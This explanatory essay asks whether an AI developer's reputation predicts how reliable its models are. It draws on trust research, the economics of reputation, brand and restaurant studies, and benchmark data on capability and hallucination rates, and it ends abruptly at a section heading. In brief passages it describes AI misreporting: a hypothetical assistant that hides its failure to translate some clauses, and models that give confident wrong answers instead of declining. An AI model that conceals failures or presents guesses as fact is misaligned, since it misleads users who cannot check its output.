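# Is a developer's reputation a valid cue to how reliable its AI system is?

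## What would make a maker's reputation a valid cue?

A maker's reputation is what people believe, accurately or not, about the quality of its past work and about its conduct. People rely on it when they choose an AI system they have not tested. For example, a tenant needs a lease translated from Finnish, which she cannot read. She can use one of two unfamiliar assistants, one from a famous laboratory and the other from a firm she has never heard of. Both produce fluent English, but this helps her little because a fluent translation can still have the notice period wrong. She picks the famous one. Whether that was sensible depends on how closely makers' reputations match the quality of their systems, and on how much weight she gave to reputation.

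### Whose name, and a reputation for what

Several companies can be involved in producing one answer. The developer trains the model, which is the system that produces the text. The product is the app or website the tenant opens, built around a model with its own instructions, filters and design. The host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. Sometimes one company does all of this, but the unknown firm's app could also be running the famous laboratory's model on a third company's machines. The tenant would then have compared two brands that use the same model.

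*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes trust in the model from trust in the company or brand that produces the system. Older workplace research gives a reason to separate the two. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, reports that employees base trust in a supervisor on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, but base trust in the organisation on perceived support and justice. General trust also does not seem to reliably predict trust in a specific person.

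A reputation also has to be for something specific. A laboratory may be known for capable models, for safe ones, or for honesty, both in what its models tell users and in what the company publishes about them. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate performance trust, the belief that a system works reliably, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. They point out that a highly capable system can still be deceptive and that an ethically aligned one can be unreliable. The tenant mostly needs capability, but an assistant that hid its failure to translate some clauses would hurt her too.

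### The lens model

The lens model is a standard way for psychologists to describe judgement from imperfect signs. Egon Brunswik developed it from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, and *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives a short modern account. The judge cannot directly observe the quality being judged, called the criterion, but can observe cues to it. A cue's validity, which Brunswik called ecological validity, is the strength of its relation to the criterion, and its utilisation is the strength of its relation to the judgement. Achievement is the correlation between judgements and the criterion over many cases.

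When the tenant chooses an assistant, the criterion is how often it translates a clause correctly, and the maker's name is a cue. The name's validity depends on the whole range of assistants on offer, so neither one bad translator from a famous laboratory nor one good translator from an unknown firm would make the cue worthless.

In Kenneth Hammond's 1955 study of clinical judgement, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation across the ten between their estimates and the patients' results on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond also measured how each Rorschach score related to IQ and to the estimates, which made it possible to separate how well the scores could predict IQ from how well the psychologists used them.

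An equation makes the separation exact. In the version that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out, accuracy comes down to a product:

achievement = matching × predictability × consistency

Matching is the correlation between what the judge's weighting of the cues would predict and what the best weighting would predict. Predictability is how well the cues, weighted as well as possible, forecast the criterion. Consistency is how steadily the judge applies her own weights. (The full equation has a further term for whatever the two weightings leave out. It drops to zero when the leftovers on the two sides are uncorrelated.)

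An invented example shows how much the wrong weights can lower achievement even when the cues stay the same. Suppose the tenant has two cues that are uncorrelated with each other. The maker's name correlates 0.2 with accuracy, and a short trial on a Finnish text whose meaning she already knows correlates 0.6. If she consistently weights them in that proportion, her achievement is 0.63. If she swaps the weights, so that the name counts three times as much as the trial, it falls to 0.38. If she uses only the name, it is 0.2.

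Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. Mean achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79 and consistency at 0.80, so on average the unpredictability of the environment reduced achievement about as much as people's weighting of the cues did. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Someone choosing an AI system faces far more than three cues, which may be partly why a single famous name appeals to them.

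### From the lens to AI systems

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) apply the lens model to AI. In their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the criterion is a system's actual trustworthiness and the judgement is its perceived trustworthiness. They define actual trustworthiness relative to a person's own standards for a particular task. A diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert might want 95%. No laboratory can therefore deserve the same level of trust from everyone.

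In their model, how well perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on whether cues are relevant, available, detected and properly used. A relevant cue correlates with actual trustworthiness, and using a cue properly means reading it correctly and giving it the right weight. A maker's name is very easy to find and notice, since it is usually on the page before the first answer. An error rate for Finnish leases would be much more relevant, but probably nobody has measured one, and if somebody has, the tenant will not open the document that contains it.

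A developer's name is likely to fall short as a cue in relevance and utilisation. Schlicker and colleagues give brand popularity as an example of a less relevant cue, and treating a popular company's logo as a sign of high accuracy as an example of poor utilisation. Their paper is conceptual, however, and measures neither. Test scores are needed to show how weak the cue is among current AI systems.

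Users also learn much of a developer's reputation second-hand. Schlicker and colleagues use the term "secondary cues" for labels, reports and testimonials that come from someone else's assessment of a system. Secondary cues save work, and most people could not do the assessment themselves. But they reflect the standards of whoever produced them, and they can be mistaken or deliberately falsified, as Volkswagen's emissions data were. If a laboratory is famous because programmers like its models, its reputation reflects programmers' standards, which may not fit the tenant's question because it isn't about code.

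She can also judge the system sensibly and still get a bad translation. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness, from a justified one, which makes proper use of the available cues. If the name was her only cue, and names do track quality to some degree, then she was justified in favouring the famous laboratory even if the translation got the notice period wrong.

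### Trust that matches reliability

Correlation misses one kind of error. The tenant could rank the two assistants correctly but still believe the better one is nearly perfect, and so skip a check she needed. Defining trust more carefully helps to describe this mistake.

For Lee and See, trust is an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. The tenant relies on the translation when she signs the lease, and she might do that without much trust because the deadline is tonight. Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the system can actually do. Lee and See describe the match with three properties, illustrated here with made-up figures:

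- **Calibration** is the match in level. If the tenant expects 95 clauses in 100 to come out right and only 80 do, her trust is 15 points too high.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. If two assistants differ by 30 points in accuracy and her trust in them differs by 5, her resolution is poor.
- **Specificity** is whether trust attaches to a particular function, or to a particular moment, instead of to the whole system at all times. If she expects 95% accuracy from everything the assistant does, and it gets 60% of rent calculations right, her trust lacks functional specificity.

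Specificity seems the hardest of these conditions for a maker's name to meet, because the name stays the same across every function of a product and every version of a model.

Both overtrust and distrust of automation can do harm, the first through misuse and the second through disuse. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

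This is why more trust is not always an improvement. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the tenant puts them at 85% and 70%. Her estimates are off by 5 and 10 points, or 7.5 on average. Then an advertising campaign for AI in general raises her trust in both by 10 points. She now puts them at 95% and 80%, and her average error rises to 12.5 points. Her resolution has not improved, since she still sees a 15-point gap where the real one is 30. Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better, and argue that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it.

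The tenant has no reason to trust a firm she has never heard of, but she has no reason to distrust it either, so treating its missing reputation as a bad one would also be an error. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate the systems on the field's most common trust questionnaire. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale running from one to the other, so a low trust score does not necessarily mean high distrust.

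### When is a cue a good one?

Liao and Sundar propose three conditions for a "warranted" trustworthiness cue. The company that displays the cue must use it truthfully. The cue must be relevant to the model's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process. It must also lead the intended users to well-calibrated trust. For a maker's name, truthfulness means at least that an app displaying a laboratory's name really runs that laboratory's model. The calibration condition is harder to meet. A researcher can check it by changing the model's quality and seeing whether users' trust changes with it, but the name on the screen stays the same.

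Liao and Sundar warn about prominent irrelevant cues, which shape people's trust without reflecting anything about the model. In their example of an imaginary symptom checker called HealthChecker, the sleek design and the chatbot format are both irrelevant cues. A famous name would be one too if the fame came from advertising, or from a search engine or phone unrelated to the model. But they count reliance on the source's reputation as well founded in the HealthChecker case, where the documentation gives the origin of the training data and includes a certificate from the company's internal review board. This is an assumption about an invented app, so it shows that a reputation could pass their test, but not how often real ones do.

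Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, set a stricter standard. They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the trustworthiness would change the trust. In their example, well-funded projects tend to have both polished interfaces and good models, because one budget pays for both. A user who trusts a system because of its interface would still trust it if somebody swapped in a worse model, so her trust is unwarranted even when the model is good.

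Some trust in famous names fails this test. If a large budget pays for both the fame and the model, the name can be a valid cue in Brunswik's sense, which requires only a correlation, but trust based on it is still unwarranted. The correlation is good enough for a single choice unless something breaks the link, for instance when the developer ships a worse model under the old name. Trust in the name is better justified where the developer would lose its reputation by releasing worse models, though even then the reputation may be slow to fall.

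Jacovi and colleagues also divide warranted trust by its source. Intrinsic trust comes from following a system's reasoning and finding that it fits what good reasoning should look like, as a patient might with a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from a system's outward behaviour, and they describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. One of their examples is a doctor who graduated from a prestigious institute with rigorous examinations. Reputation is a source of extrinsic trust, and in this example the institute's prestige is informative because of its examinations. A laboratory's name can be informative in the same way if the laboratory tests its models hard, on work like the user's, and holds back the ones that fail. Tests on computer code, for example, would be weak evidence of how reliably a model handles a Finnish lease.

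### Validity and utilisation together

With validity and utilisation measured separately, a maker's name can be in one of four positions.

| | People give the name a lot of weight | People give the name little weight |
|---|---|---|
| **The name tracks quality closely** | A good shortcut, which saves testing | Wasted information: people pass over good systems or repeat tests they did not need |
| **The name tracks quality poorly** | Overtrust in famous makers and too little trust in unknown ones | Little harm, provided people look for better cues |

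"Pick the famous one" misleads people only when they give a maker's name more or less weight than its validity justifies, and these two errors need opposite corrections. Experiments that change the maker's name and keep the answer the same measure only how much weight people give the name, so a large effect does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. The right weight can also differ from one quality to another. The tenant's laboratory might belong to a group of makers whose names predict accuracy quite well but honesty hardly at all. If she gives the name the same weight for both, she will be about right on accuracy and too trusting on honesty.

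## Why would a good name predict a good model?

A developer earns its reputation with models people have already used, but the tenant wants to know about one she hasn't. The name can help her only if something connects the old models with the new one. Quality may persist because a developer builds each model with much of what it used for the last. The developer may also have an incentive to keep quality up, because it loses future profit if it sells something bad under a valuable name. Rasmusen (2016) divides economists' models of reputation in much the same way. In some, a firm's quality is fixed and it only has to convince buyers of it, while in others the firm could cheat and needs a reason not to.

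### What carries over from one model to the next

Persistence doesn't depend on good intentions. A laboratory that has spent years cleaning its training data can reuse most of it. Its researchers remember which training runs failed, its computing power is still there, and a test that caught one model's mistakes can run on the next. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a similar reason why some firms make better products than others. A garage with expensive machinery can do good repairs more cheaply, and so can a worker with good training. (Researchers can leave for a rival, though, which a garage's machinery can't.)

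Weaknesses carry over too. If a developer's data contain little Finnish, its next model will probably also be poor at Finnish. And despite this persistence, a developer can still decide to spend less on the next model, or to test it for two weeks instead of two months. The tenant is safer if the developer would lose something by cutting back.

### What a developer loses by cutting quality

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when a firm will keep its promises even if nobody can force it to. They assumed that its managers care only about money, no court will enforce a promise, and buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. They also made the generous assumption that as soon as a firm cheats one customer, all the others know and stop buying.

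The threat of losing customers is not enough to guarantee quality. A firm that sells at cost makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that a firm will keep quality up only if it charges more than its recoverable costs and expects the extra future profit to be worth more than it would gain by cheating once. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) also finds that good products must sell above cost, and that the extra profit repays the firm for building its reputation.

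In practice buyers often fail to notice. Shapiro's working paper allows for this. When buyers always notice a cut in quality, the yearly premium has to be at least *r* times the saving, where *r* is the interest rate. When they notice only with probability *d*, it has to be at least *r*/*d* times the saving. Rearranged, the condition for keeping quality up is:

detection probability × (yearly premium ÷ interest rate) > one-time gain from cutting quality

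Suppose a laboratory's reputation brings in an extra 10 million a year. At 10% interest, that income is worth 100 million, which is the value of the reputation. The laboratory could make a one-time saving of 20 million by skimping on testing. If users were certain to find out, it would lose 100 million to save 20 million. If the chance of detection is one in five, the expected loss is also 20 million, and if the chance is any lower, the laboratory can expect to gain by skimping.

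The threshold depends heavily on how long the firm expects the premium to last. If it expects only three more years, its reputation is worth about 25 million, and it is tempted unless the chance of detection is above about 80%. The same is true if users are forgiving and a scandal destroys only a quarter of the name's value. In the extreme case, everyone knows when the firm will stop selling. It then has no reason to keep quality up in the last period, so buyers won't pay extra in that period. That removes its reason to keep quality up in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that uncertainty about the end date can prevent this. They also find that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium today, because more of its profit lies ahead. A laboratory that earns little now could therefore have a lot to lose.

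One of their conditions looks less favourable for AI. They expect reputation to work badly when a cheating firm can greatly expand its output at little extra cost, as with money, which costs almost nothing to print. Copying a model is also nearly free, although running it for more users takes computing power.

### One name on several products

Canon, known for cameras, put the same name on the photocopiers it began selling in the 1970s. Economists call this umbrella branding. Wernerfelt's *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (1988) treats the old name as a bond, meaning something valuable that the firm loses if the new product is bad. In his model, buyers who find the new product bad may conclude that the old one is bad too.

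Suppose the laboratory launches a translation app. The app alone would build a reputation worth 10 million, and the laboratory could save 5 million by making it badly. Under a new name, the saving exceeds the expected loss whenever the chance of detection is below one in two. Under the laboratory's own name, 110 million is at stake, so the saving exceeds the expected loss only when the chance is below about one in 22. The shared name changes the firm's decision only between those two figures. Above one in two, it would have made a good app anyway, and below one in 22, it would cut quality under either name. *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (2004) reaches the same general result, that a shared name secures quality when the chance of detection is in an intermediate range.

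All this assumes that users punish the whole company. If the tenant decides that the laboratory is bad at translation but keeps using its chatbot, the bond was never at risk. Some buyers react more broadly. Rasmusen cites research on a firm whose existing customers bought less of its original product after a new product failed under the same name. But Rasmusen (2012) finds that a firm can extend its reputation to another product only if it has a monopoly on at least one of the two, presumably because competition leaves other firms with just enough premium to protect the product they already sell.

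In the model in *Linking reputations through umbrella branding* (Miklós-Thal, 2012), a shared name can credibly signal that a firm's products are similar in quality, but not that the quality is high. Buyers have to learn how good the products are from one of them.

A firm can also keep its good name after the people who earned it have left. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's name is its only asset and customers cannot see when the name changes hands. Good names then have a market price, and good firms are never the only ones that buy them. An AI laboratory rarely changes owners in secret, but its best researchers can leave one by one without most users hearing of it, and those users would then be relying on a record that other people built.

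Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, finds that buyers can go on trusting a good name even when they see it sold, and that competent firms can set themselves apart by buying one. So a sale need not make a name worthless, but it does weaken the argument from persistence, because the new people may work differently.

### When users never find out

Economists call a product an experience good if buyers learn its quality by using it, as with a restaurant meal. They call it a credence good if buyers may never learn its quality, as with a car repair, where the owner often can't tell whether the car needed it. Many products fall between the two. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) studies buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after use, and finds that good firms still end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings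 in others.

Much of an AI system's everyday accuracy is close to an experience good, because users can judge it after using the system. They see whether code runs when they try it, and they discover a wrong train time at the station. Wrong facts that nobody checks are an exception.

Expert advice is nearer the credence end. The tenant can't check her translation, and she may discover a mistake in the notice period only years later, when she tries to move out, or never if she stays. If users trace a cut in quality back to the laboratory only one time in 50, its name would have to be worth a billion for the risk of losing it to outweigh a saving of 20 million. At 10% interest, the name would have to earn a premium of 100 million a year to be worth that much.

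Rare dangerous behaviour is even harder for any one user to observe. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, a person who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 1% chance of seeing it in a given year. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) makes the general point that, as long as nothing goes wrong, customers usually never learn whether a firm took care over product safety.

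Users as a group can discover harms that most of them would never see individually. If a model does harm once in 100,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, it will do harm about ten times a day, so somebody will encounter it. Whether the developer's name suffers depends on those people recognising the harm, reporting it and being believed. A big developer has slightly more to fear here. Klein and Leffler point out that when a firm is large, a customer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from it too, so bad news about the firm is more useful to them and cheating is less profitable. But even a very large number of ordinary conversations won't reveal harmful behaviour that appears only in situations that haven't come up yet.

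A laboratory's care over safety may carry over perfectly from one model to the next, but its reputation won't reflect that care if nobody could see it in the old model. A laboratory's name is therefore informative about credence qualities only if someone better equipped than the user has checked them.

### Races, lawsuits and large customers

Competition can make a developer more careful, since unhappy users can switch to a competitor, but it can also make the developer rush. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) takes up an argument by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield that developers face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs more than irresponsible development. For example, two laboratories might both prefer that both test for another two months, but each does better by releasing while the other is still testing, so neither waits.

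In the worked example, skimping on testing saves 20 million. If an early release also wins 30 million in business from a rival, the total gain is 50 million, and the laboratory is tempted to skimp whenever the chance of detection is below one in two. A laboratory that expects to lose the whole market if it comes second has even less reason to protect its name, because it expects the name to bring in little future profit. The race could instead give a leader that expects to stay ahead more reason to protect its name, since it has the most to lose. The argument is theoretical, and Rosenstock doesn't measure how often either effect occurs.

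Liability encourages quality. If a court would make the laboratory pay 100 million in damages on top of the 100 million it loses in reputation, the threshold in the original example halves to one in ten. But damages also depend on detection, so liability adds the least incentive where reputation is already weakest. Shapiro shows that a legal minimum standard reduces what a firm can gain by cutting quality while its reputation lasts, so a smaller premium is enough to keep it honest.

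Large customers help mainly by noticing poor quality. A bank can test a model on thousands of its own documents before it signs a contract, and keep checking afterwards. It can also write quality requirements into the contract, which Klein and Leffler expect to be cheaper than relying on reputation when outsiders can easily specify and measure what was promised. Hours of service are easier to specify and measure than the soundness of legal advice. The tenant benefits from the bank's checks only if she gets the same model and her task resembles the bank's.

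### Signals that are cheap to send

A developer can try to improve its reputation without improving its models. Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers convey that their technology is good for society, from ethics principles to outside audits. Publishing a list of principles is easy, and a developer that means to follow them can write the same list as one that doesn't, so nobody can use the list to tell the two apart.

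Rosenstock borrows two examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may jump high in the air, and a weak gazelle would struggle to copy the jump. Poisonous frogs are brightly coloured, and some harmless frogs have evolved the same colours, which makes the warning less reliable. A developer's equivalent of the jump would be something a careless firm would find hard or expensive, such as letting outsiders test its models and publish whatever they find.

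Signals can also become uninformative once people reward them. Rosenstock gives the example of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A developer that tunes a model to climb a public leaderboard does something similar.

Klein and Leffler argue that even fame a firm buys through advertising can be evidence of quality. The firm recovers what it spends on advertising only if customers keep paying a premium, so an expensive campaign suggests that it has future profits to protect. On this view, a celebrity's appearance in an advertisement is evidence because it was expensive, whether or not she uses the product. The reasoning still depends on customers finding out when quality drops, so it gives the tenant more reason to trust an advertised chatbot's train times than its legal translations.

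### Evidence from aspirin and restaurants

Klein and Leffler applied their theory to aspirin and argued that an expensive name brand is likely to be better than an unadvertised one. They noted that unbranded products had 7% of the market for regular aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin, where parents have more reason to worry about quality. This is evidence that buyers use brand names to judge quality (utilisation, in the lens model), but it doesn't show that brand names predict quality (validity).

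Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, studied whether brand names are a valid cue to quality by looking at what experts buy for themselves. They used the purchases of 125,114 American households from 2004 to 2011, along with surveys that identified the shoppers' occupations. They compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and quarter of the year, and who chose between a national brand and a store brand with the same active ingredient and form. At one pharmacy chain, 100 Bayer aspirins cost $6.29 and 100 of the store's own cost $1.99.

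The average household chose the national brand for 26% of its headache remedies, compared with 9% for pharmacists. Knowledge seemed to matter more generally. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in all five brands in the survey were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. The key assumption is that experts want the same things from a painkiller as everyone else. If they do, many ordinary shoppers give the brand name too much weight.

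Some brands may still tell buyers something about quality. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by only 2% on average, so experts often pay for names too. Aspirin is an unusually easy case because every packet contains the same ingredient, and two AI models can differ far more than two aspirins. But the pharmacists' choices show that a brand can sell at a much higher price for years even though informed buyers mostly ignore the name.

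Jin and Leslie tested the incentive argument more directly, using 127,111 hygiene inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. Diners can't easily judge hygiene, and until January 1998 they hardly ever saw the inspectors' scores. After that, restaurants received a window card showing a grade based on their latest score. If chains had been keeping clean to protect a shared name, their advantage in hygiene should shrink once every restaurant had a visible grade.

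It did. Average scores out of 100 were:

| | Before grade cards | After grade cards |
|---|---|---|
| All restaurants | 76.8 | 89.6 |
| Chain branches owned by the company | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chain branches run by franchisees | 81.8 | 92.9 |

The chains' lead over independent restaurants fell by about half. When Jin and Leslie followed the same restaurants over time, chains improved by 3.9 points less than independents. The remaining half of the lead could be a kind of persistence, since a chain may have procedures that make every branch easier to keep clean. Some of the narrowing may also have come from scores bunching near the top of the scale.

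Franchisees share the chain's name but keep only their own branch's profits, so if they let standards slip, other branches bear part of the loss. Before the cards, Burger King's franchised branches scored 4.9 points below its company-owned ones, and afterwards the two were level. But McDonald's franchisees scored slightly higher than its company-owned branches even before the cards, so free-riding wasn't universal. A host that runs a famous laboratory's model is like a franchisee if users blame the laboratory for whatever goes wrong.

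The restaurant evidence supports the idea that a shared name can make firms more careful about something customers can barely see, but the effect can be limited. Only 11% of the restaurants belonged to chains, and before the cards about three-quarters of all restaurants fell short of an A grade. In earlier work, Jin and Leslie found that the cards led to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, so published scores could prevent a good deal of harm that reputation alone had not.

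## How well does the name predict accuracy?

Chain restaurants in Los Angeles were cleaner on average than other restaurants, but a diner who picked a chain might still have found a cleaner independent restaurant next door. How often that happened depends on how much the two groups overlapped in cleanliness. Similarly, even if a famous laboratory's AI models are better on average, the tenant will use only one of them, so she also needs to know how widely they vary.

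### Splitting the differences between models

Suppose two developers have three models each, and all six take the same translation test:

| | Best model | Middle model | Worst model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous laboratory | 85 | 75 | 65 | 75 |
| Unknown firm | 75 | 65 | 55 | 65 |

The average of all six scores is 70. Statisticians usually measure the spread by squaring each score's distance from that average and adding up the squares, which gives 550 here. If every model had scored its own developer's average, the total would have been 150, which is the part due to differences between developers. The other 400 comes from models differing from their own developer's average. The developer share of variance is therefore 150 out of 550, or 27%.

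The correlation between name and score is the square root of that share, or 0.52. In the lens model, this is the name's cue validity. If the tenant takes one model at random from each developer, the famous laboratory's model scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings, ties in two and scores lower in one. The name is therefore a decent guide to which of two models to pick, but a much worse guide to how good the chosen model is. Her estimate of a model's score would typically be off by 9.6 points without the name and 8.2 points with it.

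### What 809 models show

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes a more elaborate split for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam of about 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects, and corrects the scores for lucky guesses.

A company's models might do well because it trained them with more computing power, because it released them later, or because it knows something its rivals don't. Mertens and colleagues separated these explanations with a regression:

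log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log(compute) + period + company + model

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Compute is the number of calculations used in training, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. One step would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term covers progress that all developers share, such as published techniques, and over the whole sample this had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The company term, the "secret sauce" of the title, is how much better a developer's models do than their compute and release date would predict. Ten major developers have their own company term, and the others fall into three groups by typical model size. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

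These explanations overlap because some companies use far more compute than others. Suppose compute alone could explain 40% of the differences in scores, company names alone 30%, and the two together 50%. The names add only 10% when counted after compute, but 30% when counted first. A Shapley decomposition averages over the possible orders, so it would attribute 20% to the names.

In the real data, compute accounted for 32% of the differences among all 809 models, and company for about 14%. Another 47% was specific to the individual model. If the company share behaves roughly like a squared correlation, 14% corresponds to a cue validity of about 0.37.

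Among subsamples, the company share went as high as 34%, and the model-specific share as low as 32%. The 34% comes from splitting the major developers' 122 models into two halves by size, and it is probably inflated. With only 61 models in each half and six to nine company terms to fit, the names would appear to explain roughly 10 to 15% of the variation even if the scores were random. This hardly affects the 14% for the full sample, but that figure misses any differences between smaller developers in the same group. Those developers made most of the 809 models, and the regression lumps them into three groups.

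The company terms also aren't very closely related to fame. Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest terms. At a level of compute where a small developer's typical model would score 50%, their typical models would score about 80%, compared with 69% for OpenAI, 68% for Anthropic and 57% for DeepSeek. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to distinguish either company from a small developer using the same compute.

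Models from the same developer differed from one another about as much as the developers did. After removing the effects of company, period and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, which is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35%. The gap between Nvidia and DeepSeek, the highest and lowest of the ten major developers, would be about 64% against 36%. Some of the variation within companies may come from a developer improving faster than the field, since the regression has one fixed term per company for the whole period.

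### Buyers can't see compute

It makes sense for a researcher to hold compute fixed when testing whether a company has special techniques. But the tenant doesn't care whether a translation is good because of clever methods or a large data centre. She usually can't find out how much compute a model used, and a famous name is partly a sign that it used a lot.

The 14% may therefore understate what a buyer can learn from the name. In the invented example with compute and company names, someone who could see only the name would get the full 30%, although names' share in the Shapley decomposition is 20%. Similarly, GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last part of the sample, and 88% of its performance came from scale, with little from OpenAI's company term. A buyer who trusted OpenAI's name would still have picked the best model on the exam.

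But compute also varies within a company. A laboratory that trains one very large model often sells much smaller ones too, and a buyer who sees only the company's name can't tell which model she has. The 14% therefore understates the tenant's position in one way and overstates it in another, and the published shares don't show how much the name alone would explain.

The sample is also old for this field. It ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the rankings. Most of the data come from a leaderboard for models that anyone can download, and many of those are modified versions of the same few base models. For some large commercial models, the compute figures are outsiders' estimates. The main results also rest on a single exam, although Mertens and colleagues ran the same analysis on a set of hard mathematics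 problems. Company mattered somewhat more on those problems, but the gap between models also grew, from 41-fold to 186-fold.

### Which of the famous names?

The name helps less if the tenant is choosing between two famous laboratories instead of a famous one and an unknown one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. The ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best available score was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so that gap equalled about four months of progress. A newer model from the third-place laboratory could therefore easily beat an older one from the leader.

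The lead has kept changing hands. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into the Intelligence Index, an overall score out of 100. OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on September 9, according to *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Seven weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Google was first. By November 18, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed Google's newest model third with 61 points, and Carbon had 60.

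A buyer who trusted Anthropic or OpenAI would have had a model near the top throughout those ten weeks. One who trusted Google might have had to wait. Google's best model was well behind until the end of September, when Gemini 4 Argon brought the company back into the top three, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). At first, Google offered both Argon and Carbon only to selected users. A buyer who believed that one of the three companies was clearly the best would soon have been wrong.

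### Knowing the answer and admitting ignorance

An overall score may not distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that makes something up. The difference matters a great deal to the tenant, who can't check the answer. If the assistant declines to explain the notice clause, she can ask somebody else.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that separates the two. It originally had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and the instructions say that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right. The hallucination rate leaves those questions out:

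hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

A model can therefore be the most knowledgeable of all and still have a terrible hallucination rate, if it nearly always guesses when its knowledge runs out. The published rates from November 2025 imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
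|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |

GPT-5 knew slightly more than Opus but gave far more wrong answers. A low hallucination rate can mislead too. Haiku had the lowest of the three, yet when it gave a definite answer it was right only about 42% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5. It mostly avoided errors by staying silent. (These questions are hard on purpose, so all three would do much better on ordinary ones.)

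Current models still differ widely in how often they hallucinate. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 beats it on accuracy. In late October, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test.

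That version also includes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scores 54 and Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus gets about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong, while Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Opus, but the tenant would probably be better off with Carbon if the same pattern holds for translation, which this test doesn't cover.

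The hallucination rates that developers publish can be very different from those on outside tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, and later the same day 2%. On AA-Omniscience, the same model's rate was 51%. The two tests measure different things, so a buyer can't compare one developer's own figure with another developer's result on an outside test.

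### Would last year's ranking have helped?

A developer's reputation is based on its past models, so a fair test is whether developers' hallucination rates in late 2025 predicted how they ranked a year later.

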